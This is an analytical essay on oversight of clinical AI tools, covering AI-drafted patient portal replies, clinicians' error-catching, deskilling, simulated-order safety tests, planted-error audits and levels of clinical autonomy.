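The 162 clinicians in Stanford's five-week pilot in the summer of 2023 used an average of 20 per cent of the drafts available to them when they replied. They spent about four and a half minutes on each reply, much as they had before. They reported less exhaustion, and their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. But fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the improvement.

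The San Diego study had a better design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to two groups that began receiving drafts three weeks apart, and also followed 70 doctors who received none. Doctors with drafts spent 22 per cent longer reading before they began to reply, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Their replies were 18 per cent longer, but their writing time did not change significantly.

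AI drafts cut response times for clinicians in New York by about 20 seconds per message, or 7 per cent, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software also drafted replies to messages that needed no answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of messages received no reply, and clinicians lose time when they read drafts for those messages.

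The largest study, *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. It reports that turnaround time rose by 8.6 per cent after the centre introduced AI drafts in December 2024, but was 29.5 per cent shorter when clinicians used a draft. Clinicians may have chosen drafts mainly for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Turnaround time also measures how long a patient waits, which can change even if the doctor's workload does not. The share of replies sent after hours did not change significantly overall, but drafts made after-hours replies less common for questions about test results that arrived during the day, and more common for messages that arrived in the evening or at weekends.

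*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Dartmouth researchers, examines how much of a draft a doctor could keep. Dartmouth's July 2026 article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but most of these served as training data. The paper tested drafts on three sets of cases, 700 in all. A program compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately, and no doctor edited the drafts.

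The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Its drafts contained 43 per cent of what the clinicians had written, but only 20 per cent of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combine these figures into an estimated 26 per cent reduction in editing.

Suppose a doctor wants to send a 100-word reply. On those averages, she would receive a draft of about 215 words, keep 43, delete 172 and write 57 more. The 26 per cent saving is relative to deleting all 215 words and then writing 100. But she can discard a draft with one click, so her choice is between writing 100 words and writing 57 after reading and cutting a long draft. Which is faster depends on how quickly she reads and types, and the study did not measure time.

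A draft can match a clinician's reply poorly and still be good. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24 per cent, so doctors evidently differ a great deal in what they tell the same patient. But some of the differences between doctors and models matter medically. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in only 2 per cent. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, the draft suggested she might need to change her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Extra training raised the small models' rate to 29 per cent, so this weakness seems fixable.

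Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, said that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. That seems too high for most doctors. The average doctor spends about 0.8 hours on messages for every eight hours of appointments, so even software that answered every message perfectly would save less than an hour. Savings may also depend on what needs correcting. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which corrections to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling corrections took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Connecting the software to the clinic's calendar might prevent many of the scheduling errors.

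### How many errors reach patients

The number of faulty replies that patients receive depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often the reviewer misses the problem:

errors reaching patients = draft error rate × reviewers' miss rate

A better model lowers the draft error rate. But a doctor who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking for them, which raises the miss rate. This table uses invented figures:

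| | Drafts with an error | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors reaching patients per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 40% | 40 |
| Much better model, equally careful reviewer | 4% | 40% | 16 |
| Much better model, less careful reviewer | 4% | 80% | 32 |
| Slightly better model, less careful reviewer | 8% | 60% | 48 |

The much better model makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but if the reviewer checks less carefully, the number reaching patients falls by only 20 per cent. With the slightly better model, more errors reach patients than before, because the reviewer's miss rate rises by half while the model's error rate falls by a fifth.

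Inattention can do only limited damage, because a doctor cannot miss more errors than the drafts contain. If a doctor stopped reading the much better model's drafts altogether, 40 errors per 1,000 would reach patients, the same number as at the start. Inattention can add even less harm where review is already poor. Physicians in the simulation missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so their miss rate could rise by half at most, and a model that made a third fewer errors could not leave their patients with more errors than before. Better models are therefore most likely to disappoint in clinics where doctors now check carefully.

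AHRQ, the federal agency that runs PSNet, calls this loss of alertness "vigilance decrement". Biro and colleagues suspected it in their simulation because most of the drafts were fine. But they did not vary the number of faulty drafts, so they could not measure how much that number affects the miss rate. A hospital could measure this by planting errors in drafts at different rates, provided it stopped the faulty replies before they reached patients.

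The calculation also counts a misspelled drug name and a missed blood clot as one error each. If a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, found some sign of this in 1,570 drafts from Stanford. Drafts that clinicians used were less likely to contain the wrong patient's data or an incomplete answer. But they were slightly more likely to omit a warning about when to seek urgent care. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so this difference depends on very few cases.

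### The argument against relying on clinicians

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) that medicine relies too much on human vigilance to keep AI safe. They recommended designing systems that help clinicians stay vigilant. Wachter had earlier investigated the San Francisco overdose, which three people in turn failed to stop.

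*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, goes further and argues that having clinicians approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend this practice, which assumes that a doctor can care for a patient and reliably correct a complex program at the same time. In the article's example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the software was right.

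With messages, the pressure on doctors comes from a lack of time. They do not have to justify correcting a draft to anyone, so they have no legal reason to leave a mistake in. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Doctors have the authority and can easily intervene with the blank-reply button. But many answer messages between appointments or at night, and they are unlikely to know which errors the model tends to make.

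If review works badly, hospitals could improve it or remove it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in which the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others favour giving AI more independence. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. The diagnostic trial in which GPT-4 alone beat physicians who had access to it supports their argument, and current models are much stronger. But that trial used written cases, whereas the woman with nausea had not said whether she might be pregnant, so somebody had to think to ask.

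### The case for keeping review

Even poor review stops some errors. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, 67 faulty replies per 1,000 reach patients, compared with 100 if nobody checks. If each check takes a minute, doctors spend about half an hour for every error they stop, which is worthwhile for a missed blood clot but not for a spelling mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. At close to that rate, sending drafts unchecked would be reckless. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital would need to measure their error rate on its own patients' messages before it stopped reviewing drafts.

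Clinicians also protect patients by choosing which drafts to use. In the Stanford sample, a checking program found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The simulation could not show this benefit well because physicians were asked to edit every draft.

Review seems to work better on narrow tasks. Hu and colleagues summarise a study of 21 common questions about the retina, in which answers that specialists produced with GPT-4's help were rated higher for quality than answers by specialists or AI alone. The specialists also reported saving time. A retina specialist has answered such questions many times, so she can compare the draft with an answer she already knows. A family doctor, by contrast, may receive a question about a rash, a refill request and a description of a possible blood clot within an hour.

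The way doctors edit also affects accuracy and workload. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI's answers were generally accurate, and much of the doctors' editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Doctors who changed the text themselves produced precise answers but had more work. Telling the AI what to change was easier but introduced errors. The researchers also saw signs of automation bias, so a narrow task does not remove the problem. A study of nine doctors and one operation is weak evidence about medicine in general, but the result fits that of the retina study.

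A second program could help by flagging likely errors. Chen and colleagues built one that compares each draft with earlier replies to similar messages. On 100 drafts that a physician had also checked, it found 58 per cent of the errors the physician had identified, and 44 per cent of its warnings were correct. Half of those drafts came from a group in which software had already detected errors, so in ordinary use a larger share of warnings would probably be false. Doctors might then start to dismiss them, as they do with drug interaction alerts. The program was also poor at detecting drafts that broke a clinic's own procedures, which are often unwritten.

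### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors if they do less of the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths but still performed some examinations without it. In the unassisted examinations, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients during the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

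The doctors were experienced, and a fall of that size would matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to work with or without AI. The centres performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. This suggests that workload or the mix of patients had changed too. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

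Both sides of the debate can use this result. Khosla and his co-authors expect doctors to lose skills as AI improves, which would make them worse reviewers. A hospital that wants to keep its reviewers could instead have them do part of their work without AI and track how well they perform. Doctors already get that practice with messages because they still write most replies themselves. If drafts improve enough for doctors to use nearly all of them, hospitals will have to arrange the practice, especially for trainees who have never answered patients without a draft.

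## What the cases share and what they predict for oversight

Five causes explain most failures of electronic health records, and each has a counterpart in clinical AI. If AI repeats that history, each cause should lead to similar problems. This table lists a falsifiable prediction for each.

| Cause of failure | Evidence from electronic records | Evidence from AI so far | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
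|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with clinicians' work | Pittsburgh doctors could not order urgent drugs until staff had registered the child | Duke nurses ignored 86% of alerts from a score that seemed to predict well | The same tool will give very different results at different hospitals | Supported |
| Low-value warnings | Doctors override about four in five drug interaction alerts | About seven in eight alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false | Clinicians will fail to act fully on most advice that interrupts them, even when it is accurate | Supported at one network |
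| Costs that fall on clinicians | Wisconsin doctors' time in the record grew by 28 minutes per eight hours of appointments | AI scribes cut that time by 13 minutes at five centres | AI tools will add to clinicians' time in the record | Contradicted for scribes |
| Liability separated from control | Suppliers' contracts made hospitals responsible for injuries involving the software | Mock jurors blamed a radiologist more often when AI had found the bleeding she missed | Doctors will order extra tests after AI warnings that they think are wrong | Untested |
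| No checks after launch | In Spokane, more than 11,000 orders went to a queue that nobody monitored | Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan results appeared | A model that nobody updates will become less accurate | Supported |

Most of the AI results were public before anyone wrote these predictions down, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be.

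### How the predictions have fared

The variation between hospitals has the most evidence. Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. Differences in how people use a tool may matter more than differences in accuracy. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites an analysis of problems with AI devices reported to the FDA. Most of the reports concerned technical faults, but problems with how people used the devices were four times as likely to involve harm.

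Price also gives the clearest example of a model losing accuracy. When the pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients in 2020, programs that predicted sepsis became much less accurate. Ordinary changes in patients and treatments tend to have the same effect more slowly. Suppliers can retrain their models, though each update may introduce new errors.

The evidence on interruptions comes mainly from Kenya. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although a panel approved of the advice in most of them. But coaching improved officers' responses in the earlier study, so a clinic that coaches its staff well might prove the prediction wrong.

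It may also fail where the advice is easy to carry out. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found that AI helped patients when its output led directly to one simple action. During surgery, for example, a warning of falling blood pressure went to an anaesthetist who could treat it immediately. Sepsis warnings had more variable results, because several people have to interpret them and act. This explanation is plausible, but the reviewers proposed it after they knew which tools had worked. Also, only 4.7 per cent of the records they examined reported verified measures of how clinicians' work changed.

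The history of electronic records was a misleading guide to how AI tools would affect clinicians' time. A hospital that concluded from it that every new tool adds work would have turned down AI scribes, which save a little time. That conclusion would have been more accurate for AI-drafted replies, which made doctors in San Diego spend longer reading without writing any faster.

A further prediction, which applies to all five causes, is that AI will improve process measures more often than it measurably improves patients' health. The evidence so far supports this. In Kenya the notes improved, but treatment failures did not fall significantly. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a trial with 20,506 patients that also improved a process measure: reminders based on machine learning raised the share of recorded conversations about serious illness from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent. But they also describe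 a pneumonia program, tested on 6,848 patients, that lowered the odds of death within 30 days by 38 per cent. They classed it among the programs that hospitals had built into their clinicians' work, rather than those that only displayed alerts. Part of the gap between process and outcome may exist because some trials were too small to detect changes in health.

### Where AI differs from electronic records

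*Déjà Vu?* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the spread of AI with the years after the 2009 subsidy and identifies three differences: the laws and regulations have changed, health workers have less capacity for new work, and the technology changes faster.

Clinical AI is also funded differently. Congress gave hospitals and doctors about $30 billion to adopt electronic records, whereas private investors have put more than $30 billion into healthcare AI companies in three years, according to Poon and colleagues. A hospital that spends its own money can more easily refuse a bad product than one that faces a penalty for not having it. But it may also prefer products that quickly pay for themselves, and increasing billing is one of the easiest ways for a product to do that.

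Brynjolfsson and Wachter are more hopeful about the pace of change. They note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months partly because nobody needed training (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Standard connections now let other companies' programs work with the main record systems, and the threat of competition pushes record vendors to add AI themselves. Wachter also told Colliver (2023) that hospital leaders are "less naïve" about new software than they used to be, and that staff shortages may reduce resistance to it.

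In 2023 they expected AI to bring gains in administrative work, such as writing notes, scheduling appointments and sending bills, before it did much for diagnosis. They were largely right, although higher bills are a loss for insurers. It is too early to judge their forecast that AI might overcome the productivity paradox in five to ten years, which runs until late 2033.

Poon and colleagues seem less sure than Brynjolfsson and Wachter that hospitals are ready. Both views could be right if managers have learned from electronic records while doctors and nurses have less energy for another change. Tools that fit into existing work, such as scribes, would then spread quickly, while tools that need a new team or routine would be hard to adopt. A group convened by JAMA similarly warned that automation can increase the demands on staff and that it is "a tall ask" to expect AI to fix burnout (Stanford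 Medicine, 2025).

Better technology should help most with low-value warnings. A language model can use the patient's latest blood test, the dose and the doctor's plan, which most drug interaction rules leave out. Better models will help less with the other causes. Making a program more accurate does not change who pays for a doctor's extra hour or who is liable for a mistake, or give a hospital a reason to test the program on its own patients.

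Poon and colleagues draw five lessons for hospitals: respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and build for the long term. The advice is sensible but almost impossible to prove wrong, because a hospital whose AI project fails could always have prepared its workforce better. It would be more useful if it included a measurable requirement, such as checking a model's accuracy locally before anyone sees its alerts.

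### Too little acceptance and too much

Doctors dismiss most pop-up alerts, yet physicians in the message simulation missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. One likely reason is that doctors tend to choose whatever takes less effort. An alert appears after the doctor has made a decision, so following it means undoing that decision. Accepting a fluent draft takes one click, while disagreeing with it means rewriting. If this is right, a hospital that replaces alerts with drafted orders will see fewer dismissals and more uncaught mistakes.

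A hospital needs to know how often clinicians follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice, so neither a low override rate nor a high acceptance rate is a good target. In the Nigerian study, clinicians followed good advice 37 per cent of the time and bad advice 34 per cent of the time.

A related prediction, that reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as drafts become more accurate, remains untested.

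### Testing hospital systems with simulated orders

Some forms of oversight do not depend on a particular doctor paying attention. The most established is a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers founded to push for safer hospitals. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how the test works.

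A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its real record system. A clinician then enters a list of drug orders for them and notes every warning or block. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system flags. The list also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports too many alerts on those. Most hospitals finish in two to three hours.

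The average score rose from 53.9 per cent in 2009 to 65.6 per cent in 2018. Hospitals did well on basic checks, such as allergies, which they caught 98 per cent of the time in 2018, but they caught only a third of the drugs that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so some of the rise may be due to different hospitals taking part.

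The choice of record supplier explained only 9.9 per cent of the variation in scores. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined hospitals that all used the same drug database, Medi-Span. With every alert switched on, the product scored 94 per cent. The hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 65.7 per cent, with scores ranging from 24.2 to 100. The record supplier accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in their scores.

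Two of the study's five authors work for the company that makes Medi-Span, and the company benefits if hospitals get the blame. The comparison is also a little unfair, because no ward could work with every alert switched on, and some hospitals had presumably removed weak ones. But that is a poor excuse for missing fatal orders, of which the hospitals caught an average of 81 per cent and the full product caught all.

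Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of hospitals met the group's standard for computerized drug ordering in 2025, up from 66 per cent in 2018. A general hospital can meet this standard even if its software misses 40 per cent of the serious errors in the test. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), clinicians must enter at least 85 per cent of drug orders by computer, and the system must flag at least 60 per cent of those errors.

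It is less certain that higher scores protect patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which every five additional points on the test were associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. The link can hardly be that strong everywhere, because in the 1998 study that made order entry famous, there were only about two preventable injuries per 100 admissions before the software was introduced, assuming five-day stays. Leah Binder, who runs Leapfrog, told Becker's Hospital Review that "hopefully" the systems that do well on the test also catch errors for real patients.

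The test's main weakness is that it gives credit for an alert whether or not anyone would heed it. The San Francisco software would have received full credit for the order of 38½ tablets because it displayed a warning. A hospital needs other evidence to learn whether such warnings work.

Even so, the method would suit AI well, and Co and colleagues call for similar tests of AI. A hospital could play recorded consultations with known facts to its AI scribe, count the errors in the notes, and repeat the test after each update. Leapfrog gives every hospital a slightly different set of orders to prevent cheating. A test of AI would need the same protection, since a supplier could otherwise train its model on the answers. Hospitals would also need a reason to take part. Leapfrog publishes safety grades, but after a federal court ruling in Florida it stopped grading 450 hospitals that had not completed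 its survey.

### Alert limits, planted errors and outcome data

A hospital could limit how many alerts its software sends. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) includes such "alert budgets" among its safeguards. If a ward accepts at most 20 interruptions a day, anyone who wants to add an alert has to show that it is more useful than an existing one. Drug alert lists grew so long because people could add warnings without giving anything up, and a limit would change that. Alerts for the most dangerous drug combinations would need an exemption, because otherwise a ward could reach its limit on a busy day before a fatal order was entered.

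Hospitals can also let software learn which alerts each doctor dismisses and hide those. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that this has been feasible only in single-site studies. It is dangerous when doctors dismiss alerts they should heed. At the hospital Edrees and colleagues studied, doctors overrode 87 per cent of alerts about the worst drug combinations, almost always wrongly. A program trained on their responses would have learned to hide those warnings.

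Limiting alerts does not stop doctors from accepting drafts too readily. A hospital can check for this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the doctors catch. If a department's doctors catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough to decide whether review is working. Judging one doctor as precisely would take 100 planted errors in her drafts alone, and if one draft in 50 contained a planted error, she would have to review 5,000 drafts. The method is therefore better for evaluating a process than for ranking individuals. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

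None of these methods would have revealed the problem in Pittsburgh, where drug injuries fell after the launch while deaths rose; only data on what happened to patients could. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish near outcomes, such as how quickly staff respond to an alert, from distant ones, such as deaths. Because near outcomes are easier to attribute to the software, Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend recording who saw each output, what that person did and what followed. They also want hospitals to decide in advance what would make them switch a tool off and how staff would work without it. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework on patients.

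The people who measure outcomes should not be the ones who sold or chose the software. Penda's own staff found no harmful advice in 100 responses, but an outside panel found it in 7.8 per cent of visits. A single hospital has too few patients to detect most effects on deaths, so several would have to pool their data. Price points out that a hospital that finds a fault in an AI tool has no obvious way to tell other hospitals.

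In a report described by Stanford Medicine, a group recommended continuous monitoring and "platform" trials, which test tools during ordinary care. Such trials could switch on new software in random order, as the Saudi sepsis trial did. For now, hospitals mostly have guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise them to monitor how safely their tools perform, according to Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

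### Five levels of clinical autonomy

How much oversight a program needs depends partly on what it can do by itself. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, criticizes existing rules for not explaining how human oversight should change as software becomes more independent. In November, Liu and Liu (2026) proposed a scale for this in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in this table are illustrations.

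| Level | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational | Presents information | Shows the latest blood test beside a drug order |
| A1, advisory | Recommends an action | Advises a lower dose of warfarin |
| A2, human-confirmed | Prepares an action that a person must approve each time | Drafts a reply for the doctor to send |
| A3, bounded delegated | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | Renews a stable prescription if recent tests are normal |
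| A4, adaptive autonomous | Manages care over time and adjusts its approach | Changes a patient's diabetes treatment over several months |

The level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so one program can be at A1 for drug doses and A2 for messages. Liu and Liu emphasise the boundary between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and the boundary between A2 and A3, where it starts to act without a person authorising each case.

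For each task, a hospital would write down what the software may do and under what conditions, much as it defines what a nurse or a trainee doctor may do. It would also prepare a "safety case", a document that lists the remaining risks and justifies this authority with evidence from where the software runs. If the conditions were no longer met, the hospital would reduce the software's authority or suspend it. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal and accept that many tasks may stay at A1 or A2.

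A2 and A3 are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. Level A2 requires explicit, informed approval. If a doctor sends drafts without reading them, her approval is explicit but not informed, and the software is in effect working at A3 without A3's safeguards, though the hospital's paperwork would still put it at A2. Planting errors in the drafts could show which level the software is actually working at.

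The scale also measures authority, not danger. An A0 display that shows the wrong patient's blood test could kill someone, while an A3 program that reschedules appointments probably would not. Liu and Liu acknowledge that others still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and whether it improves care.

### Price's case for AI that is safe without constant review

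Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that regulators leave too much of the responsibility for AI to the clinicians who use it. In an interview with Michigan Law, he said that clinicians often lack the time and training to catch AI's errors, and that many of the patients who might gain most from AI have no specialist nearby. A program that does the work of an eye specialist could help a town without one, but not if a specialist has to check every answer.

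While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals to define each clinician's role. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that it is correct, and a doctor told only to "oversee" the software may do neither well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he proposes that in the longer term the FDA and medical organisations should test AI with minimal help from clinicians, and that experts should audit random samples of a product's output once it is in use.

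The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The American Medical Informatics Association holds that human oversight should increase with the risk of harm. Price would presumably reply that high risk makes good oversight more necessary but does not make a tired doctor better at it. Physicians Practice (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone.

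Comparisons like these usually give the program the facts, which it would have to gather if it worked alone. Price's proposal handles this problem better than the argument for simply removing doctors, because testing the program with minimal clinician involvement would show whether it asks a nauseous patient if she could be pregnant. Such tests would be useful even to people who want to keep doctors involved. If a product is safe only when doctors catch its mistakes, its supplier should have to show how many they catch.

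Random audits take far less time than reviewing everything. Spending one minute on each of the 983,154 replies in the Columbia study would take more than 16,000 hours. An expert could examine a random sample of 3,000 for five minutes each in 250 hours, without the time pressure of a clinic. If she found no serious errors, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 contained one, provided she recognised every error in the sample. The full set could still contain nearly 1,000 serious errors, and an audit finds a mistake only after the patient has received the reply. Audits therefore suit tasks such as scheduling, where errors are common enough to find and mild enough to correct later, but they are a poor substitute for full review when a rare mistake could kill a patient.

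Price's proposal also contains a tension, because the clinics with the most to gain from independent AI, those without specialists, are the least able to check that it works on their own patients. He describes a program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital where it was built but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A national test would not reliably catch such a fault, so each clinic would need to do its own check. Price wants policymakers, academic centres and nonprofits to develop shared standards for clinics without specialists, but these clinics would also need outside auditors and someone to pay the auditors.
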